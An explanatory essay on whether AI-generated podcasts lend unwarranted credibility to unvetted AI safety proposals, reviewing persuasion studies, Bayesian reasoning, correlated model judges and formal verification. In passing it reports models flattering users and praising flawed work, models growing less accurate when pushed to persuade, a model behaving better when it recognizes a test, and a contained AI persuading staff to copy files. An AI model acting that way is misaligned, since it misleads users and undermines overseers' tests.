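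People are better protected against the effect of repetition if they judge whether each claim is true when they first hear it. Brashier, Eliseev and Marsh (2020) found this in *An initial accuracy focus prevents illusory truth*, and Ye and colleagues confirm the general pattern. When people rated the truth of statements during the first presentation, the later effect of repetition was 0.10, which is not reliably different from zero. When they only read or heard the statements, it was 0.47. The protection seems to fade after about two days. Ye and colleagues suggest that rating statements works by prompting people to recall what they know, which is little help with a new theory in a field they have never studied. A podcast also keeps playing while listeners are still thinking about the last claim, unless they pause it.

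In the meta-analysis, information about the claims themselves gave the strongest protection. When people got some sign during the first presentation that a statement was false, repetition on average made it seem slightly *less* true than a new statement (−0.18). Wording such as "it is unlikely that" worked (−0.57), and correction at the end of the presentation worked best (−1.12), though each of these figures rests on only seven measurements. Labels alone had no reliable effect. Such signs have to come from someone who knows which claims are false, and no such person has yet checked an unvetted proposal.

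## Do AI-generated podcasts change what people believe?

AI-generated podcasts can change what people believe, at least a little. In one experiment, people who heard a slanted NotebookLM podcast tended to move toward its side, compared with people who heard a balanced one. But an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers found no clear difference between a podcast and a short written summary. That result matters for the second link in the chain, which requires a podcast to persuade people more than a paper or plain abstract would. Neither experiment was about AI safety.

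### An experiment with slanted podcasts

Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From SERPs to Sound*, analyzed responses from 483 people in the United States. (A SERP is a search engine results page.) Each person considered one of six statements. Three were moderately controversial: that cell phone radiation is safe, that social networking sites are good for society, and that obesity is a disease. The other three were highly controversial and dealt with admitting more refugees, carrying guns without a permit, and legal abortion.

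For each statement, the researchers chose ten web pages, five in favor and five against, and had NotebookLM make three podcasts. One focused on the supporting pages, one on the opposing pages, and one balanced the two. About half the participants heard a podcast and then looked at a page of search results with the same slant. The others saw the search results first. Everyone rated their agreement with the statement from −3 to +3 at the start, between the two sources, and at the end.

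People who began with a supportive podcast moved 0.641 points further toward agreeing with the statement than people who began with a balanced one (95% confidence interval 0.024 to 1.245). This difference is about 11% of the scale's six-point range, but the interval is wide, running from almost no difference to more than one point.

That was one of eight comparisons between slanted and balanced material, two of which were statistically significant (in bold).

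| What people had just heard or seen | Slant | Change relative to balanced material | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Podcast, first | Supporting | **+0.64** | 0.02 to 1.25 |
| Podcast, first | Opposing | −0.44 | −1.00 to 0.12 |
| Podcast, second | Supporting | +0.17 | −0.23 to 0.57 |
| Podcast, second | Opposing | **−0.51** | −0.93 to −0.12 |
| Search results, first | Supporting | −0.16 | −0.58 to 0.29 |
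| Search results, first | Opposing | +0.35 | −0.22 to 0.85 |
| Search results, second | Supporting | −0.28 | −0.63 to 0.01 |
| Search results, second | Opposing | −0.17 | −0.58 to 0.20 |

Both significant results came right after a podcast. All four podcast results also go in the direction of the slant, while only one of the four search results does. This pattern is a better reason to think the podcasts had an effect than the 0.641 alone. But Wang and colleagues don't report a direct test of whether podcasts changed beliefs more than search results did. And if nothing had any effect and the eight comparisons were independent, at least one would still be significant about 34% of the time. Neither result would remain significant after the usual correction for eight comparisons.

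About 41% of the participants ended with the same attitude they started with. The other 59% changed, but some would probably have picked a different number anyway when asked the same question three times. The study had no control group that answered the questions without hearing or reading anything, so it can't show how many. Comparing slanted podcasts with balanced ones partly solves this problem, but it measures only the effect of the slant. If the hosts' enthusiasm makes every idea seem more important, including in balanced episodes, this comparison wouldn't detect it.

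The paper's headline finding is that people who heard the podcast first changed their attitudes more. Its own statistical model doesn't support this. In simplified form, the model is

attitude = a + bS + c₁T₁ + c₂T₂ + d₁ST₁ + d₂ST₂ + other terms

S is 1 for people who saw the search results first and 0 for people who heard the podcast first. T₁ changes from 0 to 1 after the first source, and T₂ does the same after the second. Before the first source, T₁ and T₂ are both 0, so the order can appear only in bS. The headline result, b = −0.376 (p = 0.034), therefore describes a difference between the groups *before* the experiment began, which presumably arose by chance. If order had affected how much people changed, the effect would have appeared in d₁ or d₂, and neither was significant. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that order mainly influenced baseline attitudes, but they still present the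 result as a difference in attitude change.

They also found no sign that knowledge of AI made a difference. This is weak evidence, because the test pooled supportive and opposing material. If knowing less about AI made people easier to sway in both directions, the two effects could have canceled out.

### Ten minutes of audio or one minute of text

*How do AI-generated Podcasts Influence the Opinions of Users on Debated Topics?* (Wang, 2025) had already compared formats directly, using nearly the same topics with 324 people. It was a master's thesis that two of the later coauthors supervised. Each person considered two topics by hearing a podcast, reading a summary written by NotebookLM, or looking at a page of search results.

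The slant moved opinions in the expected direction in all three formats. The format made no significant difference (p = 0.524). Opinions moved by an average of 0.94 points in either direction after a podcast, 0.90 after a summary and 0.82 after search results.

Participants spent an average of 602 seconds on the podcast page and 67 seconds on the summary page, yet the two formats changed opinions by about the same amount. The summary is the closest thing in either experiment to a paper's abstract, so this comparison is the most direct evidence on the second link, and it counts against that link. However, about 108 people per format may have been too few to detect a small advantage for podcasts.

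A podcast could still do more damage than an abstract by reaching more people. If 500 people play an episode and only 20 would have opened the paper, the theory gains believers even if audio is no more persuasive than text.

The participants were probably more attentive than ordinary listeners. In a small pilot study, none of the six people who heard a podcast changed their attitude. Wang then added a tutorial, along with quiz questions to encourage people to pay attention. In the 2026 experiment, each correct answer earned a £0.25 bonus. Even so, some people in the thesis study listened for less than three minutes. Someone who plays an episode about a safety theory while cooking, with no quiz at the end, may take in very little of it.

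### Do listeners trust the hosts?

People can distrust a speaker and still absorb what the speaker says, so trust has to be studied separately, and there is less evidence about it. In *Voices of Authority?!*, Hebbel-Seeger (2026) played 60 people the same five-and-a-half-minute NotebookLM conversation about AI-generated videos in higher education. One group knew that AI had made it, and the other was told nothing about its origin. Everyone then rated the hosts' trustworthiness and expertise, their own confidence in the content, and the need to fact-check it.

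Only the last rating differed significantly between the groups (p = 0.038). Hebbel-Seeger concludes that people who knew about the AI felt less need to check the content. But according to the note under the results, 1 meant "fully agree" and 5 meant "fully disagree". By that scale, the people who knew (average 2.00) agreed more strongly than the others (2.57) that the content needed checking, and they also rated the hosts slightly less trustworthy. Either the note or the conclusion is backward. The study could not have settled the question anyway, because only one of four results was significant and the participants came from the personal networks of student assistants.

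In *What Happens When College Students Critique AI-Generated Podcasts*, Goldstein describes how a New York University class on the podcasting business chose and rated shows by Inception Point AI, a company that once produced 3,000 episodes a week. The students gave the shows an average rating of 2.3 out of 5. They complained that the conversations were flat and oddly emotionless, and for the more factual shows, nearly all of them would rather have read the information.

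This is some evidence against the idea that a smooth synthetic voice easily wins people over. But the students knew the shows were AI-made, and people who take a podcasting class probably have higher standards than most. They also rated quality rather than truth, and a listener can believe a program they find dull. The instructional shows did better because the students wanted only information from them. An episode explaining a safety theory is closer to those shows than to a program that depends on its host's personality.

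Hosts can also influence how listeners feel. In *GenPod*, Ku, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used AI to turn news articles about the difficulties of food delivery workers and controversies among Olympic sports fans into podcasts of under four minutes, with one version emphasizing solutions and the other emphasizing problems. In a study with 65 listeners, the version about solutions reduced negative emotions more. The researchers did not measure beliefs. A podcast about a theory that claims to solve alignment also emphasizes a solution, so it could leave people less worried about AI even if they couldn't explain the theory or why it should work.

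A larger trial may provide more evidence about trust. *Helping people understand health research* (2025), an entry in the ISRCTN clinical trial registry, describes a study by Isabel O'Byrne and colleagues at the University of Galway. Participants hear three podcasts of 6 to 8 minutes about health research, either all AI-assisted or all made by people, and rate statements such as "I trust the information". The AI-assisted podcasts pass the test for trust if they score no more than half a point below the human-made ones on a five-point scale. According to the blog post *AI Health Podcasts*, the researchers planned to enroll 458 adults without telling them which kind they were hearing. The registry lists the study as completed, with a planned end date of April 2026, but the entry contains no results.

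The trial's results will apply only loosely to an amateur's theory, because the podcasts explain summaries from Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence, and experts check and revise every script. The researchers originally planned to compare AI-assisted podcasts with written summaries, but in February 2026 the registry entry changed to a comparison with human-made podcasts. The trial can therefore show whether people trust AI-assisted podcasts less than human-made ones, but not whether they trust podcasts more than written summaries.

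The same group had already run a trial with written summaries, *Comparison of AI-assisted and human-generated plain language summaries for Cochrane reviews*, which 453 people completed. According to *AI Health Podcasts*, people understood and trusted the AI-assisted versions about as much as the human-written ones. But human reviewers had first corrected critical numerical errors in the AI-assisted versions. An author who uploads a theory to NotebookLM can release the podcast without anyone checking it for errors first.

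### What makes a language model persuasive?

Much larger experiments have tested persuasion in written chats. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three studies with 76,977 British adults in total. The researchers instructed language models to argue for a particular political position, then compared participants' opinions, on a 100-point scale, with those of people who had no such conversation.

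Some participants read a 200-word message by the model instead of chatting with it. A chat with GPT-4o was 2.94 points (41%) more persuasive than its message, which implies that the message moved people by about 7 points and the chat by about 10. An Audio Overview played from start to finish is one-way, like the message, so 7 points is probably the better estimate of its effect. In other respects, such as length, an episode resembles the chats, which lasted nine minutes on average. It is even more like a chat if the listener interrupts the hosts with questions.

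Part of the effect lasted. One month after the GPT-4o chats, between 36% and 42% of the original shift remained.

Models were most persuasive when they supplied many facts. The researchers tried eight instructions, including telling stories and appealing to people's moral values. Models told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved people the most, by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for models simply told to be as persuasive as possible. Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion. Tailoring the argument to the individual added only 0.43 points. A tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model added about 1.59 points, while two versions of GPT-4o that differed in their later training were 3.50 points apart.

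Wang's ten-minute podcasts didn't easily beat the one-minute summaries, although they should have if only the number of claims mattered. Perhaps this was because much of an episode is banter, or because people stopped paying attention. The finding about facts may therefore apply less to listening than to reading.

The changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Overall, 81% of the models' claims in these chats were accurate. When the researchers told the newer version of GPT-4o to concentrate on facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other instructions. For the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions, they estimated that 29.7% of claims were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16.0%.

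The false claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a Llama model to make information up, it produced more inaccurate claims but was not significantly more persuasive. A model told to produce more facts may run out of true ones. The researchers could detect these errors by having a second model look the claims up on the web, and professional fact-checkers confirmed that its ratings were usually sound. Nobody could look up a podcast host's claim that a new training method prevents deception, because the only source would be the theory's author.

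An Audio Overview may persuade some listeners, but its effect is probably smaller than these figures suggest. Hackenburg and colleagues instructed their models to change people's minds, while Google's developers describe instructing the podcast hosts to be interesting.

Language models can also persuade people out of false beliefs. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported in 2024 that conversations with an AI model durably reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. A similar conversation might help someone who had fallen for a bad theory of alignment. But a model that argues against a famous conspiracy theory can draw on years of investigations and published rebuttals, which don't exist for a theory that nobody has checked. The model would have to find the flaw itself, and models often fail to do that in tests with false theorems.

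In a more recent study, *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) had 3,208 Americans chat with GPT-4.1 about housing or with Grok 4.5 about one of 15 political topics. People who received no warning moved an average of 8.42 points toward the model's position. This is close to the British results, but the confidence interval is very wide, from 0.50 to 16.34. The study also had no comparison group that skipped the conversation, and the models usually argued against a person's starting view. Someone who began at 98 out of 100 had almost no room to move up, so part of the shift might have happened without any persuasion. Orchinik and Rand, who designed the study to test a warning, say the figure is not a clean estimate of persuasion.

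### Labels and warnings

Telling people that AI wrote something has little effect on whether it persuades them. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), people read messages about public policies. Some messages were labeled as written by AI, some as written by a human, and some had no label. The messages moved people's views by 9.74 points on average. Of the people who saw a label, 94.6% believed it, but the labels made no significant difference to how far people's views moved, how accurate they thought the message was, or whether they intended to share it.

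AI labels seem to affect what people think of the source. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a review, describes a study in which people rated an adviser as less competent after learning that it was an AI, but thought the advice was just as good and were just as willing to use it. Hebbel-Seeger cites a meta-analysis of 13 studies in which disclosing the use of AI consistently reduced trust.

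The evidence is mixed. The same review describes an experiment in which people judged the same arguments significantly less persuasive when they were labeled as coming from AI rather than from a human, especially a human expert. But people may call an argument unpersuasive and still move toward its conclusion. To detect such a change, researchers have to measure people's opinions before and after they see the argument, or compare their opinions with those of people who never saw it.

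An AI label on a podcast might therefore make listeners think less of the hosts without making them think less of the theory. Because the theory has a human author, a listener could dismiss the hosts as software and still credit the author for an idea the hosts made sound impressive.

Orchinik and Rand had more success with a warning. Before the conversation, some participants read that language models can sound confident without being accurate, that people can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may emphasize one side of an issue. The warning reduced the shift in opinion by 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 60%). Also telling participants which side the model would take made no significant further difference. The warning did not significantly reduce participants' general trust in AI.

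This warning worked much better than warnings about polished presentation, such as the one given to viewers of glitchy job interviews. It may have worked because it gave people a reason to expect a one-sided case, which a label such as "AI-generated" does not do, but the studies differ in too many other ways to be sure.

A similar warning on a podcast might read "The theory's author made this podcast with software that tries to make any document sound interesting." This would be accurate for most such episodes. But it would probably make listeners more doubtful about sound theories as well as unsound ones, since it gives no information about whether the theory works. Orchinik and Rand also point out that warnings may work differently for factual beliefs than for political attitudes. The person who posts the podcast could most easily add the warning, but is often the theory's author and so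 has the least reason to add it.

### Listeners who know nothing about alignment

None of these experiments used a technical AI safety proposal. Most Americans already have opinions about abortion and guns, while most people have never heard of a given theory of alignment, and many have never heard of alignment at all. Weakly held opinions seem to move more easily. In Wang's thesis, podcasts moved people by an average of 1.13 points on moderately controversial topics and 0.76 on highly controversial ones. This suggests that a newcomer to alignment could be easier to influence than most of the participants. A critic may also find it easier to change a newcomer's first opinion, but few critics respond to obscure theories.

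The kind of question matters too. Views on whether abortion should be legal depend largely on a person's values, and someone who changes their mind about it after a podcast has not necessarily made a mistake. But whether a training method stops an AI from deceiving people is a factual question that listeners can't answer from their values or everyday experience, so they have to rely more on what the hosts tell them. The statements about cell phone radiation and obesity are somewhat closer to the AI question, but most people have owned a phone and have heard conflicting claims about both subjects.

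Someone who hears a slanted podcast about guns will also hear the other side elsewhere, but someone who searches for an unvetted theory by name may find only its author's pages. Wang and colleagues tested something similar, because their search results had the same slant as the podcast. After a supportive podcast, supportive search results did not move people further toward the statement than balanced material did. They moved people slightly less, but the difference was not significant (−0.28). The study therefore provides no evidence that a second favorable source adds to the effect of the first.

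Even if a podcast had the full 7-point effect of a written message, the effect would be modest. For example, a listener who would give a theory a 20% chance of working after learning only its title would give it 27% after hearing the podcast. If the increase faded as the effect of the GPT-4o chats did, about 3 points would remain after a month, and few people would donate money or change careers because of a difference that small.

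But individual changes can differ widely from the average. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, 80 of the 483 participants switched sides on the question, although some may have moved only from slight agreement to slight disagreement. For a safety theory, one listener who becomes completely convinced and has money to give could matter more than a thousand who become slightly more favorable. Average shifts on a rating scale are very little help in estimating how often that happens.

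## When is praise from a summary evidence of quality?

A listener who becomes more confident in a theory after hearing the hosts praise it has not necessarily made a mistake. It depends on whether the hosts praise sound proposals more often than unsound ones. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new information, shows how much the praise should count:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

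The prior odds are the odds that the proposal is sound before a listener hears the podcast, and the posterior odds are the odds afterward. The likelihood ratio is the probability of hearing praise if the proposal is sound, divided by the probability of hearing it if the proposal is unsound.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 2% of unvetted proposals are sound, and that the hosts praise 98% of the sound proposals and 95% of the unsound ones. The likelihood ratio is 0.98/0.95, or about 1.03, so praise moves the odds that a proposal is sound from 1 to 49 to about 1.03 to 49. A listener's confidence in the proposal should therefore rise only from 2% to about 2.06%.

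If the listener takes the hosts for human experts who choose what to recommend, and assumes that such experts praise 60% of sound proposals and 5% of unsound ones, the likelihood ratio is 12. The posterior odds are then 12 to 49, and the listener concludes that the theory has about a 20% chance of being sound. Roughly 18 percentage points of that are unwarranted, because the listener reasoned correctly but from a wrong assumption about who was talking.

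Nobody has measured the rates for podcasts. The nearest evidence is from *BadScientist*, where model reviewers passed papers with faulty proofs about as often as ordinary conference submissions. That suggests a ratio close to 1.

Praise and criticism are informative only if sound and unsound proposals receive them at different rates, so a critic who attacks everything is no more informative than one who praises everything. With the invented numbers above, the listener would learn more from a lack of praise than from praise. The hosts withhold praise from 2% of sound proposals and 5% of unsound ones, a ratio of 0.4, which lowers the probability that the proposal is sound from 2% to about 0.8%.

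### Why ten summaries are not ten opinions

An author might make podcasts with several tools and point out that all the podcasts are positive. If their assessments were independent, the listener could multiply the likelihood ratios. Even then, it would take about 80 podcasts with a ratio of 1.03 to justify the 20% estimate that the mistaken listener reached after one.

The verdicts are not independent, and this matters more when the reviewers are good. If two reviewers each praise 60% of sound proposals and 5% of unsound ones, and they err independently, praise from both raises the probability of soundness from 2% to 75%. But if they have similar blind spots, the second might praise 80% of the sound proposals that the first praised and 50% of the unsound ones. Among those proposals, the second reviewer's praise is only 1.6 times as likely for a sound proposal as for an unsound one, so praise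 from both raises the probability to 28%.

In that example the two reviewers' errors have a correlation of about 0.5, which is realistic for language models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses in 400 cases. The models were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have by chance. A standard formula converts such correlations into an equivalent number of independent judges:

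n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Here k is the number of judges, ρ is the average correlation between their errors, and n_eff is the equivalent number of independent judges. Three judges with a correlation of 0.56 are equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. As k grows, n_eff approaches 1/ρ, so at this correlation any number of judges is equivalent to fewer than two independent ones.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The nine models were equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. When they all agreed, they matched the human majority 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same ability would have done so 99.99% of the time. Some of the sentence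 pairs are ambiguous, so a few of the "errors" may be reasonable readings, but unanimous agreement among the models was still much weaker evidence than it would have been from independent judges.

Switching to another company's model may not help much. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labeling and one of the few to separate judges by model family, found a correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same family and 0.34 between judges from different families. But Hossain and colleagues found almost no such difference among frontier models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they chose randomly among the three wrong answers. More accurate models agreed on their errors more often.

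People share errors too, though apparently fewer. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. None of these studies involved podcasts. Podcast verdicts could be even more strongly correlated, because an instruction to be engaging pushes every tool that follows it toward sounding pleased.

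Authors can also choose which episode to post. Suppose a tool praises 90% of sound proposals and 50% of unsound ones, so that praise is 1.8 times as likely for a sound proposal. If an author generates five episodes independently and posts the most favorable, an unsound proposal will get at least one episode full of praise 97% of the time, and a sound one almost 100% of the time. Praise in the posted episode is then only 1.03 times as likely for a sound proposal, and listeners have no way of knowing about the other four episodes.

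### Does anyone stand behind the praise?

People often accept praise they can't check because somebody stands behind it. If a respected alignment researcher calls a theory promising and it turns out to be hopeless, colleagues will give less weight to that researcher's next recommendation. In *LLM-generated text is not testimony*, the LessWrong writer TsviBT (2025) argues that text from a language model has no such backing, and describes a model's sentence as "said by no one, to no one, for no reason". TsviBT holds that a person who asserts something stakes some reputation on it, and that others can track how reliable the person is, ask follow-up questions and see how the person's view develops.

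Judging whether praise is evidence of quality involves tracing it to its origin. If Bob and Carol both speak badly of Alice, but each is only repeating what Eve told them, there is only one accusation. Similarly, two hosts discussing an unvetted paper add no independent testimony to that of the person who wrote it. A listener can interrupt to ask why a host called the theory elegant, but the model would compose a reason on the spot, and that reason may be unrelated to the earlier praise.

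Commenters objected to the essay's claim that no mind behind the text is investigating anything. One pointed out that GPT-5 could already write code, correct its own mistakes and look up information. That objection is stronger now that models have solved famous open problems in mathematics, but it doesn't affect the argument about reputation. TsviBT adds that even if models are minds, their text is not the testimony of the person who posts it.

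LessWrong's moderators drew on the essay for the site's March 2026 rules on model-written text, announced in *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)* (2026). In the comments, the moderator Raemon was less worried about false "I" statements than about "implicit vouching": anyone who publishes a sentence suggests that it is interesting and belongs in the conversation, even if it isn't their own opinion. Raemon's concern fits podcasts better, because hosts can avoid giving a verdict on a theory and still imply that it is worth a listener's time.

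Another commenter described writing something yourself as a "proof-of-work". A ten-minute program used to take days to make, so its existence was some evidence that a person had found the subject worth that effort. Such a program now takes minutes to make, so its existence alone is little evidence of that.

The person who posts a podcast could explicitly vouch for it. In the same discussion, the researcher Neel Nanda, who dictates drafts and has a model tidy them, suggested letting authors declare that they stand by a text as if they had written it. Site staff doubted this would work, because they had found people surprisingly bad at judging whether it was true of their own posts. If the podcast is about the poster's own theory, the declaration would be almost no evidence that the theory is sound, since people believe in their own theories whether or not they are sound.

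Philosophers disagree about whether machines can testify. Richard Moran argued in 2005 that telling someone something means assuring them that it is true and accepting responsibility for its truth. By that standard a synthetic host can't testify, because nobody can hold it responsible. Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller proposed in 2020 that machines can produce "quasi-testimony", which works like testimony in some respects but does not come from a being with moral standing. They also thought machines could speak sensibly only in settings their makers had planned for, which is not true of language models.

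People can learn a lot from things that vouch for nothing. Doctors rely on thermometers, which have no reputation to lose, because high readings are much more common in people with a fever. A commenter on TsviBT's essay gave two examples that show when it matters who or what produced a text. A 2,000-digit number that disproves the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about a simple arithmetic procedure, would be equally valuable if a model had produced it, because anyone with a computer could verify it. By contrast, a collection of Vietnam veterans' accounts of abuses they witnessed would be worthless if a model had made them up.

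An AI-generated podcast about a safety theory can contain both claims about the paper and reports of personal reactions. A listener can look up "The proof assumes that the AI can't copy itself" in the paper, but "this one really stopped me in my tracks" reports an experience that nobody had. The testimony argument is a good reason to ignore the second remark. It doesn't rule out treating a model's verdict as an instrument reading, but someone would first have to test how accurate the model's verdicts are.

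### A paired test

The way to test podcast hosts as an instrument is to give them something broken and see whether they notice:

1. Choose a proposal that experts have examined and consider sound.
2. Make a copy with one fatal flaw, such as a reversed implication or a missing control group, and leave everything else alone.
3. Generate several episodes from each version with the same settings.
4. Ask people who don't know which version an episode came from to rate how strongly the hosts endorse the proposal.

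If the hosts praise the proposal in 48 of 50 episodes about intact documents and in 47 of 50 about broken ones, the likelihood ratio for this kind of flaw is about 1.02, so listeners should ignore the praise. Rating the warmth of each episode can reveal smaller differences. If the flaw made no difference, the intact version would receive the warmer episode in 15 or more of 20 pairs only about 2% of the time. Hossain and colleagues recommend the same basic approach for model judges, measuring their accuracy and shared mistakes on a small set of trusted examples before relying on them.

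The documents should be unpublished, because the model may otherwise detect the change only because the original was in its training data. Planted flaws may also be easier to find than natural ones, which the author believed and wrote the rest of the paper to fit. If the model corrects the flaw without mentioning it, the praise will not fall, and the test will correctly count this against the tool.

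An author can run a rough test in an afternoon by asking a friend to add a serious flaw to a copy of the paper, then comparing the episodes generated from the two versions. If the hosts praise both equally, their praise for the original is not evidence of its quality. If they praise the flawed version noticeably less, the tool can detect that flaw, but the original may still have others.

### Checks for authors

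eggsyntax (2025), in *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn’t real*, gives advice to people whose chatbot has told them they have discovered something important. It starts with a quick test. The author opens a leading model that has never discussed the idea, ideally from a new account with no memory of earlier conversations. A ready-made prompt asks the model for a critical analysis, including whether the mathematics is correct and whether this looks like real research or like the work of someone who has been fooled. To avoid inviting flattery, the prompt doesn't mention that the idea is the user's own.

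eggsyntax tells authors to decide how much weight to give the answer *before* they see it. Bayes' rule supports this. If praise would make an author more confident, criticism has to make the author less confident, and someone who plans to dismiss criticism can't count praise as evidence either. eggsyntax also warns against taking a critical answer back to the original chatbot, which may well explain it away.

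The likelihood ratio of the fresh model's verdict is also unknown. A prompt that mentions people who have fooled themselves could lead the model to criticize sound work too. The model could also be too lenient. eggsyntax wrote in the comments that Gemini still slipped into flattery with this prompt, though that was in 2025.

The next step depends much less on a model's opinion. The author states a specific, quantitative hypothesis, designs an experiment that could prove it wrong, publicly registers the predicted result and then runs the experiment. For example, someone proposing a training method might predict that it will at least halve the rate of deceptive answers on a test set that somebody else chose. If a sound method would pass 80% of the time and an unsound one 10%, a pass has a likelihood ratio of 8 and raises a 2% chance that the method is sound to 14%. eggsyntax suggests asking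 people for feedback only after this, with a short write-up that links to the model's evaluation, the registered prediction and the data.

Charlie Steiner, a commenter, called the experimental step the weakest part of the essay. Steiner argued that science has no fixed set of requirements, and that making observations without a hypothesis, building equipment, explaining existing results more simply and proposing an experiment for others to run all count. An author who hopes to have made a breakthrough could see a strict checklist as a weapon for winning the argument. Steiner would ask instead whether the author knows the state of the art and has done the hard work of making the idea useful to other scientists.

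eggsyntax agreed with most of this but worried about how it would sound to the intended readers. People who have been fooled would seize on any statement that they don't always need a testable hypothesis. Many of the ideas eggsyntax had read were too vague to predict anything.

Steiner's point applies especially to AI safety, where much respected work consists of arguments and definitions. But Steiner also granted that the steps are a great way to convince skeptics without much work on their part. By Bayes' rule, a registered prediction that comes true is strong evidence because unsound theories seldom produce one, even though many sound theories never make such a prediction.

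### When a computer can check the work

Checking a mathematical proof is a much better test of quality than praise from a summary, and it can expose specific errors. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, reporting progress on 372 open problems. It withdrew three of them the next day. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two used.

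Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that about 45% of the papers came with code in Lean, a programming language for proofs. A small program called a kernel checks such a proof and rejects it if any step fails, however well the paper reads. The three withdrawn papers had no Lean code.

Suppose authors can produce a complete Lean proof for only half of their true theorems, and one false theorem in 10,000 passes Lean's check. The likelihood ratio for passing is then 5,000, which would raise a 2% chance that a theorem is true to 99%. A check can be this informative without passing most sound work, as long as it almost never passes unsound work.

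Somebody still has to check what the code proves. Fermat's last theorem is about positive whole numbers, but Lean's natural numbers include zero, so a natural-looking Lean version given by Xena is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Of the 290 results in OpenAI's release with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never said that it did. The code for a paper on Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, proves one of the paper's corollaries instead. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts the share of problems with a complete Lean certificate at 42%.

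Lean's checkers are also more independent of one another than the language models in a panel are. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes a command that rechecks a proof with four kernels besides the official one. One of them, con-leche, comes with a formal proof of its own consistency. Another runs the same method in a different programming language, so a bug in one language's software is very unlikely to affect both. When an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November 2026, people used con-leche to check it, as the kernel's creator recounts in *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026).

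A result can have both a check like this and someone who vouches for it. In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, about an earlier set of results, OpenAI attributed the arguments to its model but wrote "we take responsibility for their correctness". Readers could therefore run the code and also hold OpenAI responsible for errors.

### Which safety proposals allow anything similar?

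Some proposals contain mathematics that Lean could check directly, such as a claimed proof that an agent will never resist being switched off. Lean can show that the conclusion follows from the definitions, but not that a trained neural network fits the definition of "agent". This problem is harder than the one with Fermat's last theorem, because mathematicians can agree on what that theorem should say, while deciding what an alignment theorem should say often takes most of the effort.

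Proposals to contain an AI system rather than change its goals are better candidates for formal verification, because they depend partly on ordinary software. In April 2026, Signal, the Beneficial AI Foundation and the organization that develops Lean announced a project to verify the Signal messaging protocol and its code, which protect the messages of more than 100 million people, according to de Moura's talk *Lean* (2026). Similar methods could prove that a program gives an AI system access only to certain files, but not that the system won't persuade an employee to copy the others.

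Training methods and monitoring tools need to be tested with experiments. Other people can rerun the experiments on different models, which makes a false claim much less likely to survive. But a good result on today's models is weaker evidence about more capable ones, and a model that recognizes a test may behave better during it than afterward.

Arguments about systems that don't exist yet are the hardest to check, though critics can still look for counterexamples, as Barnes and Christiano did for safety through debate. Critics can do the same for an unvetted theory only if it makes a claim specific enough for a counterexample to contradict.

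## What happens to model-assisted proposals on forums and preprint servers?

Moderators decide which theories appear on the sites where AI safety researchers publish, and critics can't look for counterexamples to a theory they never see. Moderators now receive so many submissions written with chatbots that they can't examine the ideas in each one. They often judge a submission by who or what wrote it instead, so they can reject a theory without finding anything wrong with it.

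### What moderators report

In 2025 the LessWrong moderator Raemon, in *Raemon's Shortform*, estimated that 10 to 20 new users a day were submitting posts about an "emergent, recursive process" they had discovered while talking to a chatbot. A colleague's table suggested about 8 a day in the most recent month, up from less than one. The lower figure puzzled Raemon, who saw about 30 new users each morning and thought the team rejected more than half of them for AI-written posts. One possible explanation was that moderators put off the annoying job, so submissions piled up.

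Another moderator complained of a dozen obviously AI-written posts a day and linked to 12 from the previous 12 hours. These figures are the impressions of people who screen submissions, not measured rates. They cover different kinds of posts, and nobody checked how many of the rejected posts a model had written. Still, they suggest around ten posts a day, which is a lot for a site that, by one user's count, accepted 507 posts in February 2026 (about 18 a day).

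The figures don't show how common such theories are elsewhere, because chatbots send their users to LessWrong. One user spent 20 minutes asking several chatbots where to publish this kind of discovery, and they all suggested the site.

LessWrong's *Moderation Log* publicly lists rejected posts, with reasons. Of the ten in a snapshot from the summer of 2025, moderators rejected seven under the rule against AI-written or heavily AI-assisted work, one as "Not obviously not Language Model", and two as "Difficult to evaluate, with potential yellow flags". About half of the posts described frameworks for AI, such as a new way to evaluate its reasoning. The others covered subjects such as consciousness in quantum physics and a redesigned economy. The moderators did not list falsehood as a reason for any of the rejections, so the theories remain unvetted.

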